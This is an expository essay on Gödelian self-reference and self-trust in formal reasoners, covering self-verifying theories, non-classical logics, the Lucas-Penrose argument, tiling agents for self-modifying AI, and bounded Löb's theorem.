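The logician Georg Kreisel objected that results about Q have no philosophical interest. Q cannot prove basic facts about its provability formula, so in his view the usual formula for "Q is consistent" does not express consistency in Q. Bezboruah and Shepherdson accepted this objection, but Visser does not. Kreisel seems to have accepted that the same formula can express consistency in a stronger theory, and Visser sees no reason why its meaning should change when we ask whether a weaker theory can prove it. Similarly, when mathematicians ask whether they can prove a theorem without the axiom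 of choice, they take the theorem to mean the same thing with or without the axiom.

Kreisel's objection may still affect whether we should describe Q as a reasoner with beliefs about itself. But a theory that contains Q and proves the formula in Pudlák's theorem is inconsistent however we interpret the formula.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

The logician Dan Willard found consistent theories that prove their own consistency. They contain a self-referential axiom, roughly "No one can derive 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one." The diagonal lemma makes such an axiom easy to write, and Stephen Kleene had described similar ones. Adding one to a theory usually makes the theory inconsistent, so the hard part is finding theories that stay consistent.

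Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, explains that this depends on which operations the theory can prove always give a result and which method of proof the axiom covers. Textbooks often use Hilbert-style proofs, which include modus ponens. A semantic tableau instead starts by denying the theorem, then breaks the denial and the axioms into simpler parts until every branch contains a sentence and its negation.

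| Method of proof | Some theories can prove their own consistency if they | Theories generally cannot if they |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert-style | do not prove even that every number has a successor | prove that every number has a successor |
| Semantic tableau | prove that any two numbers have a sum | prove that any two numbers have a product |

Willard's main theories are in the bottom row. They treat multiplication as a relation between three numbers, so they can state that x times y is z, and prove that the order of x and y does not matter. But they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. For example, they do not prove that every number has a square.

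Multiplication matters because it makes numbers grow quickly. Starting from 2, doubling n times gives a number with n + 2 binary digits, while squaring n times gives one with about 2ⁿ. After 300 squarings, the number has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gödel's argument requires a theory to reason from one proof to the existence of other, longer proofs, which have larger code numbers. A theory that cannot prove that sufficiently large numbers exist cannot complete the argument.

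The method of proof matters for a similar reason. With modus ponens, one can prove a lemma once and reuse it. A tableau proof of the same theorem may have to be enormously longer. The second derivability condition is hard to meet for tableaux because the theory would have to prove that this longer proof exists.

Willard's theories can allow some reuse of lemmas, provided that each lemma is a universal claim (that every number has a property a program can check) or the negation of one. Allowing lemmas of the next level of complexity, such as "Every number has a successor", makes the theory inconsistent. If a theory has proved that it can always multiply by a certain number, applying this lemma twice proves that it can always multiply by the square of that number. Repeating this step n times proves that a number with about 2ⁿ digits exists, even without a general axiom about multiplication.

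*How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) describes an even smaller change with the same effect. Ordinary tableaux can prove every instance of excluded middle, "p or not p". Letting proofs use these instances as axioms doesn't change which theorems follow from a given set of axioms, but it makes some proofs shorter. The self-referential axiom must then exclude contradictions reached by the shorter proofs, and adding this version makes the theory inconsistent.

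The theories can still prove a surprising amount of mathematics. For any system whose axioms are true of the whole numbers, such as Peano arithmetic, Willard constructs a consistent theory that proves all of the system's universal theorems and also proves the theory's own consistency for tableau proofs. The theory does this partly by assumption. In the case of Peano arithmetic, it has an axiom for each universal claim that if Peano arithmetic proves the claim, the claim is true. For the claim 0 = 1, this axiom amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

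The theories also prove that multiplication with rounding, as computers perform it, always gives a result. They can produce the left and right halves of an exact product separately. Willard suggests that this would be enough for most engineering, although a mathematician would still want the product itself. He calls the theories' proofs of their own consistency "fragmentary" because they do not cover stronger methods of proof. These proofs also rely on an axiom, so they give no independent reason to trust the theories.

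### Proving consistency one number at a time

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) keeps all of Peano arithmetic but states consistency differently. He replaces the single statement "No number codes a proof of a contradiction" with a series of statements, one for each number: 0 does not code such a proof, 1 does not, and so on. A program takes any number n and produces a proof in Peano arithmetic of the statement for n, and Peano arithmetic proves that the program always succeeds. Artemov argues that this series is what Hilbert meant by consistency, and that Gödel's single formula is a stronger claim.

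One objection is that an inconsistent system would also prove every statement in the series. Artemov replies that the reason to believe the system is consistent is the ordinary mathematical argument behind the program, which would fail for an inconsistent system. Formalising the argument only checks that it uses no assumptions from outside Peano arithmetic. Willard, discussing an earlier version, considers the approach useful but not a complete solution, because Hilbert wanted one theorem instead of infinitely many.

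Peano arithmetic therefore proves that each statement in the series is provable, but it cannot prove that all of them are true, because that would require a self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out. Such a reasoner stays safe because it never comes to believe ¬B⊥, the belief that starts the consistency predicament.

### Using an assumption only once

Another way to stop the arguments is to change the rules of logic. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then p", where p is any claim. Here is Curry's argument again, this time keeping track of how often it uses its supposition:

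1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then what C claims holds: if C is true, then p. **(first use of the supposition)**
3. C is true, so p. **(second use)**
4. So if C is true, then p.
5. This is what C claims, so C is true.
6. So p.

The argument uses the supposition twice to reach p, but step 4 mentions it only once. A rule called contraction allows this. Without it, step 4 gives only "If C is true, then if C is true, then p." This is not what C claims, so step 5 does not follow.

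The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the liar argument twice uses the assumption that the liar sentence is true, first to infer that it is not true and then to obtain a contradiction. Priest, in Inference, identifies a contraction step in Löb's proof. The argument from the islander's remark also depends on one. The conceited type 1 reasoner uses Bp once to infer p and once to infer ¬p, then concludes ¬Bp as if it had used Bp only once.

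Ordinary reasoning depends heavily on contraction. To get from x = 3 to x + x = 6, for example, we use the first equation twice. Without contraction, "and" has two distinct meanings. The first lets a reasoner that has "p and q" use either p or q but not both, while the second lets it use both but requires a separate copy of an assumption for each. Priest suspects that arithmetic without contraction would lose many standard results, though few people have studied it.

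The main philosophical objection to a logic that counts how often a premise is used is that reasoning from a fact does not use it up. Such a logic makes sense for money, which is gone once we spend it. It is harder to explain why we could infer something from a truth once but not twice, except that using it twice leads to paradox.

Some logicians reject steps other than contraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories that accept step 3 but deny that it justifies the conditional in step 4, and others that reject the final use of modus ponens. Another approach keeps every classically valid argument but does not always allow a reasoner to chain them together. A reasoner using it could accept that p implies q and that q implies r without accepting that p implies r.

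### Containing a contradiction

A paraconsistent reasoner can believe a contradiction without believing everything else. In Priest's logic LP, some sentences, including the liar sentence, are both true and false.

LP stops a contradiction from implying everything by rejecting the step from ¬p and "p or the moon is made of cheese" to "The moon is made of cheese". If p is both true and false, ¬p is true because p is false, and "p or the moon is made of cheese" is true because p is true, but the conclusion is only false.

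The drawback is that the same step is useful when no contradiction is involved. People use it when they know that their keys are in the car or the kitchen, find that they are not in the car, and conclude that they are in the kitchen. Standard mathematics also treats "if p, then q" as "not p, or q", so giving up this step means giving up modus ponens. Priest points out that this does less damage than one might expect. Some paraconsistent systems prove every truth of arithmetic, as well as Bp → p for every p. However, they also prove both Gödel's sentence and its negation, so a proof of p in such a system does not rule out a proof of ¬p.

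Curry's argument does not use "not", so a paraconsistent reasoner whose "if" obeys both modus ponens and contraction will still believe everything. To avoid this, it needs to restrict its "if" as well as its "not".

### Declining to judge the liar

Other logicians avoid the contradiction by giving up excluded middle. Kripke constructs the meaning of "true" in stages. At first, no sentence counts as true or false. Each stage adds the sentences that the previous stage has settled, until there are none left to add. The liar sentence never counts as either. A reasoner that follows this theory accepts neither the liar sentence nor its negation, and does not accept that one of them must hold.

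Giving up excluded middle does not by itself protect a reasoner from the liar sentence. Suppose that the liar sentence is true. It follows that it is not true, and in many logics without excluded middle the reasoner can still conclude from this that the supposition was wrong. The liar sentence is then not true. But this conclusion is the liar sentence itself, so the sentence is also true, which is a contradiction. The reasoner also has to give up this way of refuting a supposition.

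The three-valued logic usually used with Kripke's construction does this, but it has no logical truths, not even "If p, then p". A reasoner using it also cannot assert that, for every sentence, if the sentence is true, then what it claims holds. Jan Łukasiewicz devised a three-valued logic with a better "if", but a reasoner using it can still prove any claim p from a variant of Curry's sentence: "If this sentence is true, then if it is true, p." Hartry Field's theory (2008) has an "if" that avoids these problems, but it is much more complicated.

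Truth-value gaps also suit the liar sentence better than the islander's remark, which is about what the visitor will believe. It would be odd to say there is no fact about what she will believe merely because considering the remark would get her into trouble. A paraconsistent treatment has the same difficulty, since it would imply that she both does and does not believe the same thing.

### Revenge sentences

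A defence against paradox usually introduces a new way to describe the troublesome sentences. Critics can then use this description to construct another paradox, known as a revenge sentence. Suppose that a reasoner calls the liar sentence "defective", meaning neither true nor false, and then considers this sentence:

"This sentence is not true, or it is defective."

The sentence "This sentence is untrue or defective" remains paradoxical even if we call it defective. If it is true, it is neither untrue nor defective, so its claim is wrong. If it is false, it is untrue, so its first half holds and it is true. If it is defective, its second half holds, so it is also true.

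Defenders of gaps can reply that the reasoner's language has no word for "defective", but then the reasoner cannot state its own solution. In the logic used with Kripke's construction, the claim that the liar sentence is neither true nor false is equivalent to the claim that it is both. A defender has to reject both claims without accepting their negations. Field instead introduces the term "determinately true" so that he can say the liar sentence is not determinately true. The sentence "This sentence is not determinately true" then requires a stronger notion, and so on without end.

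A paraconsistent reasoner can call the liar sentence both true and false, but it has trouble saying that an ordinary sentence is true and not also false. Suppose it has a phrase, "only true", that excludes falsity. Now take the sentence "This sentence is not only true." If the sentence is only true, then it is true, so it is not only true. If it is not only true, then it is true, because that is what it states, so it must also be false. But if it is false, then it is only true. A reasoner that accepts this contradiction can no longer use "only true" to exclude anything.

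A similar argument works against a reasoner that gives up contraction. The reasoner may want to mark some truths as reusable, such as the theorems of arithmetic, so that it can use them as often as it likes. Let D be "If D is reusably true, then p." If the reasoner supposes that D is reusably true, it may use the supposition twice, and Curry's argument again leads to D. The reasoner has now proved D without any suppositions, so it should count D as reusable, and p follows. To avoid this, it has to restrict the word "reusable".

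According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Julien Murzi and Lorenzo Rossi (2020) argue that the main non-classical theories of truth cannot adequately describe either the paradoxical sentences or the unparadoxical ones. Some philosophers reply that a theory of truth does not have to express everything about how it works. This defence is reasonable for a formal language, but less so for a reasoner that is supposed to understand why it declines to answer.

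### Weakness or one missing ability

A reasoner is not safe just because it is weak. Q cannot even prove that addition is associative, yet any theory that contains Q and proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Willard's theories prove every universal theorem of Peano arithmetic, and they can prove their own consistency while remaining consistent. If their proofs may use excluded middle as an axiom, a given set of axioms still has the same consequences, but the theories can no longer prove their own consistency without becoming inconsistent.

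A reasoner is safe from a particular argument if it lacks an ability the argument needs, and different arguments need different abilities. A reasoner that does not know that it notices its own beliefs can safely believe itself consistent, but this does not protect it from Kaplan and Montague's argument, which never uses that knowledge. Giving up contraction blocks more of the arguments, including all four of Smullyan's proofs about the islander, since each uses the supposition Bp twice, but it also blocks much ordinary reasoning.

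A reasoner loses much less by giving up self-trust. Smullyan's visitor with no opinion about her own accuracy still had all of classical logic, and the islander's remark did not lead her to any false beliefs.

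## Can a stronger reasoner believe what a weaker one cannot?

A type 4 visitor who accepts the islander's remark cannot safely believe that she is consistent, but somebody else can. The same is true of formal systems. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, but a theory with more axioms can. That theory has its own Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove.

### Adding consistency as an axiom

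Peano arithmetic (PA₀) proves that its Gödel sentence, G₀, is true exactly when PA₀ does not prove G₀. Like the type 4 visitor, it also proves that G₀ is true exactly when PA₀ is consistent. PA₀ could therefore prove G₀ if it could prove its own consistency, but the second incompleteness theorem rules that out.

Adding "PA₀ is consistent" to PA₀ as an axiom gives a new theory, PA₁. PA₁ keeps all the old axioms, so it still proves that this statement is equivalent to G₀, and therefore proves G₀. Proving G₀ doesn't make PA₁ inconsistent, because G₀ is only about what PA₀ proves. PA₁ is like a bystander who knows that the visitor is consistent, overhears the islander tell the visitor "You will never believe that I am a knight", and correctly concludes that the islander is a knight.

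The diagonal lemma also gives PA₁ a Gödel sentence, G₁, which is true exactly when PA₁ does not prove it. PA₁ proves that G₁ is true exactly when PA₁ is consistent. But its new axiom rules out only contradictions that follow from the old axioms, not those that follow from the old axioms and the new one together. If PA₁ could prove its own consistency, it would be inconsistent. Proving G₁ therefore takes a third theory, PA₂, which adds the axiom "PA₁ is consistent" and has a Gödel sentence of its own.

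| Theory | Axioms | Gödel sentences it proves | Gödel sentence it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA₀ | Peano arithmetic | None of these | G₀ |
| PA₁ | PA₀ and "PA₀ is consistent" | G₀ | G₁ |
| PA₂ | PA₁ and "PA₁ is consistent" | G₀ and G₁ | G₂ |

If the axioms of PA₀ are true of the whole numbers, every theory in the sequence is consistent, because each new axiom is then true as well. We can combine the axioms of PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on into a single theory that proves the Gödel sentence of every theory in the sequence. A program can still list the combined theory's axioms, so that theory has its own Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes the same construction for set theory. The construction continues through the infinite ordinals, which number the steps that come after infinitely many others, until the language can no longer describe the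 combined theory.

Gödel observed in a 1951 lecture that anyone who sees that some axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and so knows something the axioms do not imply. Someone who sees that PA₀ is correct therefore has good reason to move to PA₁, but someone who doubts PA₀ does not, because PA₁ proves the consistency of PA₀ only by assuming it.

### Rosser's sentence

A reasoner could also extend PA₀ by adding the false axiom "PA₀ is inconsistent". The resulting theory is consistent, but it proves its own inconsistency. It also proves that its Gödel sentence is true exactly when the theory is consistent, so it disproves the sentence even though the sentence is true.

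Gödel's original theorem excludes such theories by assuming more than consistency. They are ω-inconsistent, like the Friedman–Sheard theory of truth. An ω-inconsistent theory proves that some number has a certain property, but also proves of each particular number that it does not. Paul Halmos compared this to a mother who tells her child that there is something he can do, then forbids each thing in turn. Gödel showed that a theory of the right kind never proves its Gödel sentence if it is consistent, and never disproves it if it is ω-consistent.

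The visitor in *Forever Undecided* who wrongly concludes that the islander is a knave has the same defect if she keeps track of her beliefs day by day. She believes that she will someday believe he is a knight, but as long as she stays consistent, she comes to believe of each day that she did not believe it that day.

Ordinary consistency is enough to stop a formal system from proving or disproving the sentence that Rosser found in 1936. For a system that proves its theorems one after another, this is a sentence r that is true exactly when the system does not prove r before it proves ¬r. The version on the island of knights and knaves is "You will never believe I'm a knight before you believe I'm a knave."

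Suppose the system is consistent but proves ¬r as its thousandth theorem. By the equivalence, ¬r implies that the system proved r first, so r must be among the first 999 theorems. Because the system is consistent, r is not among them, and the system can prove this by checking all 999. It therefore proves r, which makes it inconsistent. If it proves r first, a similar check leads it to prove ¬r. With Gödel's sentence, a proof of the sentence might come at any later stage, so no finite search can rule it out.

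Rosser's sentence thus needs a weaker consistency assumption, but the system must be able to reason about the order of its proofs. Peano arithmetic can do this, and so can every extension of it, including the one with the false axiom. Using Rosser's sentence still does not end the sequence of theories, because PA₁ has a Rosser sentence of its own, even though it proves the one for PA₀. It can prove that one because if PA₀ is consistent, PA₀ never proves the sentence, so the sentence is true.

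### Lucas's argument and Whiteley's reply

Some philosophers have argued that the limits on these theories do not apply to people. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues that no machine can adequately model the human mind. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system. If the system is consistent, the machine will never produce the system's Gödel sentence. Lucas argues that a person who follows Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true, and so can do something the machine cannot.

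An opponent might build a second machine that produces the first one's Gödel sentence, but the second machine will have a Gödel sentence too. So will a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically, since it corresponds to the theory that combines the whole sequence. Alan Turing had objected in 1950 that a person can triumph over only one machine at a time. Lucas replies that this is enough, because he wants to show that the mind is different from any machine his opponent specifies, not that it is superior to every machine.

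The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied in an article with almost the same title, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could not settle the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes his counterexample: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts this sentence, he contradicts himself. To stay consistent he must not assert it, which makes it a truth he cannot consistently assert.

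Anyone except Lucas can freely assert Whiteley's sentence. Yet nobody would conclude that Whiteley's mind works on different principles from Lucas's, and Lucas could easily make up a similar sentence about Whiteley. So recognising a truth that a machine cannot produce does not by itself show that a person is not a machine. We can also replace "assert" with "believe" in the sentence, in case Lucas replies that he can see its truth without asserting it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1981 that we would not even believe such a sentence, and Martin and Engleman defended Lucas against him in 1990.

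### Whether people know that they are consistent

Lucas's argument also has a gap, because Gödel's proof shows only that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the machine is consistent. Hilary Putnam objected that Lucas can see that the conditional is true, but his argument needs him to see that the Gödel sentence itself is true whenever the machine is consistent. People may have good reasons to think Peano arithmetic is consistent, but they may be unable to tell whether a program as complicated as a human brain is. As Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967, they may not even be able to work out what its Gödel sentence is.

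In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect first read in 1990, Lucas (2003) answers that his opponent has to supply the missing premise. Anyone who claims that a particular machine represents the mind should be able to say whether the machine would affirm its own Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent and will affirm anything, unlike a mind. If it would not, there is something it cannot prove, so it is consistent, and a person can conclude that the sentence is true.

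The person then learns from the opponent, not by insight, that the machine is consistent. If the machine received the same information as an axiom, it could prove the sentence too, just as PA₁ proves G₀. In his 1961 paper, Lucas holds that adding the axiom would make it a different machine, whereas a mind can reflect on itself and remain the same mind. Gödel's theorem does not support that claim about minds. Lucas remarks that his thesis begins to look more like conceptual analysis than mathematical discovery.

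If the machine is supposed to be the person's own mind, she has to know that she is consistent. Lucas thinks this is reasonable because people correct their contradictions when they notice them and do not assert just anything, as an inconsistent system would. This is good evidence that a person's beliefs are not useless, but it does not rule out a contradiction that nobody has noticed. Lucas admits that the everyday idea of a set contained such a contradiction.

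The physicist Roger Penrose developed Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers finds two arguments in the second book in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). In the first argument, Penrose claims that if a formal system F captured our reasoning, we could recognise each of its axioms and rules as valid, and so know that F is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Chalmers objects that F might be a simulation of a whole brain. One can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as hard to understand as the program.

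Penrose's second argument does not require us to recognise that F is sound by examining it. Chalmers simplifies it as follows:

1. Suppose I know that I am F.
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. Adding the true statement "I am F" gives a larger system, F′, which is also sound.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. But I am F with the added knowledge that I am F, so I can prove no more than F′.
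5. This is a contradiction, so I cannot know that I am any formal system.

Chalmers considers this argument much better than its predecessors, but he blames the contradiction on the second step, where the person claims to know that she is sound. He supposes that she knows Peano arithmetic and is, in effect, a type 4 reasoner. If she is also certain that she is consistent, then she is inconsistent, by Smullyan's consistency predicament. The proof does not depend on her being a machine, so the contradiction arises even if she is not one, but it disappears if she gives up her certainty.

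Chalmers's result concerns beliefs that a person holds "unassailably", so she could still be fairly confident that she is consistent. This would not make the argument work, because she would then be only fairly confident of her Gödel sentence, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from being equally confident.

### Lucas's argument as a paradox

In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), Schwarz raises a more general doubt about Lucas's argument, which assumes that people can reason coherently about their own mathematical knowledge. The knower paradox suggests that they cannot. Montague's sentence δ, which is equivalent to "I do not know δ", follows from premises that a person seems to know. She should therefore come to know δ by following the proof, but the same premises imply that she does not know it. Schwarz thinks the easiest way out is to deny that following this proof gives her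 knowledge, but then Lucas cannot take for granted that following Gödel's proof does.

A reader of Schwarz's post replied that the trouble may come from truth rather than knowledge. "The baby is ignorant of p" implies p, just as "The baby knows p" does, because people can only be ignorant of facts. Montague's argument, applied to a sentence equivalent to "The baby is not ignorant of this sentence", then proves that the sentence is true and that the baby is not ignorant of it. This result is absurd and gives no information about what babies know. Schwarz agreed that paradoxes are unsurprising for any notion that implies truth, and said that this was partly why belief interested him.

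His argument about belief covers everything that follows in Peano arithmetic from a person's mathematical beliefs, whether or not she has drawn the conclusions. If a program could list her beliefs, and they are consistent with Peano arithmetic, then Löb's theorem applies to "follows from my beliefs", even if she is poor at logic and does not notice what she believes. *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives the example of a person who believes that 1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from her mathematical beliefs. If that belief is itself one of her mathematical beliefs, then 1 + 1 = 3 does follow from them.

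The same reader found a gap in this argument. The argument shows that a reasoner cannot believe a certain sentence of arithmetic, which describes a program that lists her beliefs. But someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 can still think "My mathematical beliefs are consistent" without believing any such sentence. If she has finitely many beliefs, the obvious way to write the sentence is to list their code numbers. The sentence's own code number would then normally be larger than any on the list, so it would not be one of her beliefs anyway. Schwarz conceded the gap but still suspects that there is a real paradox.

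He concludes that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, and that no serious philosophical argument should rest on them. Critics of Lucas need only the weaker claim that he has not shown that a person can know her own Gödel sentence.

### Trusting a successor

A reasoner that cannot vouch for itself also has difficulty vouching for another that reasons in the same way. A program that can rewrite its own code faces this problem when it decides whether to trust the new version. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

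Suppose that an agent acts only when it has proved, in a theory T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with a theory T′. It might reason as follows:

1. The successor will perform an action only if T′ proves that the action is safe.
2. If T′ proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

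The second step has the form Bp → p, where B means "provable in T′". If T′ is the same theory as T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove this step only if it can also prove p. The agent needs the step for every possible action, so it would have to prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

The agent cannot simply check the successor's proofs, because it has to approve the successor before they are written. A successor is also most useful in situations that the agent has not yet analysed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that a theory of trust allow for a successor whose choices the agent cannot predict.

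An agent can justify the second step if its own theory is stronger than its successor's. PA₁ proves that PA₀ is consistent, which is enough if "safe" means that a condition a program can check holds at every future moment. If PA₀ proved an action safe but the condition failed at some moment, PA₀ could also prove that it failed, and so would be inconsistent. An agent that uses PA₁ can therefore build one that uses PA₀.

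The successor's theory cannot contain everything in the agent's theory. If it did, it would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. Under this approach, an agent that uses PA₂ can build one that uses PA₁, which can build one that uses PA₀, and each rewrite lowers the theory's strength by one level. An agent that starts with the theory combining the whole sequence can choose a successor that uses PA₁₀₀ or PA₁₀₀₀, but each later successor drops a level until none remain.

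Small risks add up over many rewritings, so an agent may need proof even though people trust each other without it. If each rewriting has an independent one-in-a-million chance of introducing a serious error, the chance of at least one such error in a million rewritings is about 63%.

Another suggestion is for the agent to keep its trust outside its logic, with a rule to act on anything that someone proves in T. It could then leave the search for proofs to a successor that uses T. But the rule has the same effect as an extra axiom that whatever T proves is true. The agent has moved one step up the sequence, and it still cannot vouch for a successor that follows the same rule.

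In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with probability. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents choose whatever has the highest expected value, and one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The agents are also "updateless", meaning they do what they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

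In the simplest version, the agent chooses its whole plan at once, including its response to every possible observation. Demski and his co-authors assume that the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it reaches its decisions. Any plan in which the agent rewrites itself is then exactly as good as one in which it behaves as the rewritten agent would, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every decision, which leaves no later decision-maker to trust. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation.

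A second version chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, even though pressing green both times would earn more, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself.

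To prove that the second version has no reason to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it never falls into such traps. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. They then try narrower assumptions, such as that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation. Their first proof for the second version avoids Löb's theorem but still assumes that the agent trusts itself.

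## How do limits on time and proof length change the effect?

Smullyan's reasoners, and the formal systems that resemble them, have unlimited time. A reasoner that stops early can avoid a harmful argument, but only if the argument is too long to finish before the limit. It can also miss an answer that it would have reached with more time.

### A sentence about its own short proofs

Take the sentence "This sentence has no proof shorter than n steps", where n is some particular number and the proofs are those of Peano arithmetic (PA₀). A single step can be too long for any computer to store, so logicians often count symbols instead. Let s be the sentence "This sentence has no proof with n or fewer symbols." If PA₀ is consistent, it can prove s, but only with longer proofs:

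1. Suppose PA₀ had a proof of s with n or fewer symbols. Then s would be false.
2. PA₀ could check this proof and so prove that it exists, which amounts to proving ¬s.
3. PA₀ would then prove both s and ¬s. Since it is consistent, s has no proof with n or fewer symbols.
4. That is what s claims, so s is true.
5. Only finitely many strings have n or fewer symbols. PA₀ can go through them one by one and show that none is a proof of s. This is itself a proof of s, and it has more than n symbols.

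A reasoner that stops at n symbols therefore never settles s, while one with the same axioms and a large enough limit does. By contrast, no amount of time enables PA₀ to prove Gödel's own sentence. Replacing n with the second reasoner's own limit gives another sentence, which that reasoner cannot settle in time.

Extra axioms can take the place of extra time. PA₁, which adds the axiom that PA₀ is consistent, can prove s by steps 1 to 4, and this proof stays short even when n is huge. If n is 10¹⁰⁰, every proof of s in PA₀ has more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, traces the general idea to a 1936 paper in which Gödel stated that moving from one order of arithmetic to the next shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can bound.

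### The cost of limited self-trust

PA₀ cannot prove that it is consistent, but for any given n it can prove Con(n), the statement that no PA₀ proof with n or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction. One way to prove Con(n) is to check every string of up to n symbols, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n, and so does the length of the proof. The question is whether shorter proofs exist.

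Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, explains that the method adapts Gödel's argument. A sentence like s has a short proof from a statement of limited consistency. Since s has no short proof on its own, the consistency statement cannot have a very short one either.

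Friedman asked whether a proof of polynomial length exists, meaning one whose length is at most some fixed power of n. Pudlák found such proofs in 1986, although analogy with Gödel's theorem might suggest that none exist. A proof with n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and arithmetic can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity, though not for all its sentences. PA₀ can therefore show that every line of a short proof is true, and so that no short proof ends in a contradiction. For some theories and proof rules, Pudlák later showed that the shortest proof has length between roughly n/(log n)² and a fixed multiple of n.

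A reasoner can thus trust itself to a limited extent, but in those cases the proof that justifies the trust is almost as long as the reasoning it covers. The proof may have to be much longer when a weaker system is used to justify trust in a stronger one. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes an imaginary sceptic, Ulphia, who finds only finite statements such as Con(n) meaningful. A proof of Con(n) for a large n, from principles she accepts, might convince her that looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic is a waste of time. But if she accepts only a weaker system, the length of its proofs of Con(n) may grow faster than any polynomial in n, as Pudlák and others conjecture. In that case, any proof that someone could show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

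*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes a version of the conjecture in which a theory has no polynomial-length proofs of limited consistency for the theory formed by adding its own consistency as an axiom. If this holds for PA₀, an agent that uses PA₀ cannot vouch for a successor that uses PA₁ using short proofs, even over a limited stretch of reasoning. A proof of such conjectures would also show that P ≠ NP, i.e. that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Strengthening a theory does not always make its limited consistency this hard to prove. Pudlák reports that Pavel Hrubeš used a sentence like Rosser's to construct an unprovable truth that can be added to a theory while the original theory still has polynomial-length proofs of the enlarged theory's limited consistency.

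A reasoner might save time by finding out whether a short proof exists before searching for one. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel suggested that a machine might need only about n or n² steps to decide whether a formula has a proof with n symbols. If so, it could replace mathematicians in answering yes-or-no questions. Buss uses another self-referential formula to show that no machine can do this in much fewer than n steps. The formula states, in effect, "Machine M does not accept this formula within δn steps", where δ is a small fixed fraction. If the formula is true, it has a proof with n or fewer symbols. If M accepted it within δn steps, the formula would be false and M would have made a mistake. A reliable M therefore does not accept it that quickly, so the formula is true and has a proof of the required length, and M must take more than δn steps to accept it.

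### Löb's theorem with a budget

By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if p is provable, then p" also proves p. The standard argument allows proofs of any length, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that it usually still works for a reasoner that searches only through proofs up to some length.

Write B(p, k) for "p has a proof with k or fewer symbols". Let pₖ be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable budget that grows with k. Critch's theorem is:

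**If f grows fast enough, and the system proves that B(pₖ, f(k)) → pₖ for every k, then the system proves pₖ for every k above some threshold.**

The proof follows Löb's and keeps track of lengths. It uses a second budget g(k), smaller than f(k).

1. By a version of the diagonal lemma, there are sentences ψₖ for which the system proves ψₖ ↔ (B(ψₖ, g(k)) → pₖ).
2. Suppose ψₖ has a proof within g(k) symbols. The system can check this proof, so it can also prove B(ψₖ, g(k)). From ψₖ and B(ψₖ, g(k)) it can infer pₖ.
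3. This proof of pₖ has more than g(k) symbols, but if k is large enough it still fits within f(k). By the assumption of self-trust, pₖ is true.
4. So B(ψₖ, g(k)) → pₖ, which is equivalent to ψₖ. The system has now proved ψₖ for every large enough k.
5. Steps 1 to 4 are a single general proof. To apply it to a particular k, the system has to write out k, which takes about log k symbols. If k is large enough, the result fits within g(k), so B(ψₖ, g(k)).
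6. From steps 4 and 5, the system concludes pₖ.

The argument could fail at step 3 or step 5 if too few symbols are allowed. To prevent this, f has to grow faster than the number of symbols needed to prove that a proof of about log k symbols exists. Critch expects that in a well-designed system, this number is roughly proportional to the length of the proof being shown to exist. f would then only have to grow faster than log k, which is a weak condition. When k rises from a million to a trillion, its base-2 logarithm only doubles, from about 20 to about 40.

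A reasoner with limited time or proof length is still affected if the limit is high enough, because the argument barely gets longer as the limit rises. The theorem doesn't apply to lower limits, so a reasoner with a very low limit may be safe.

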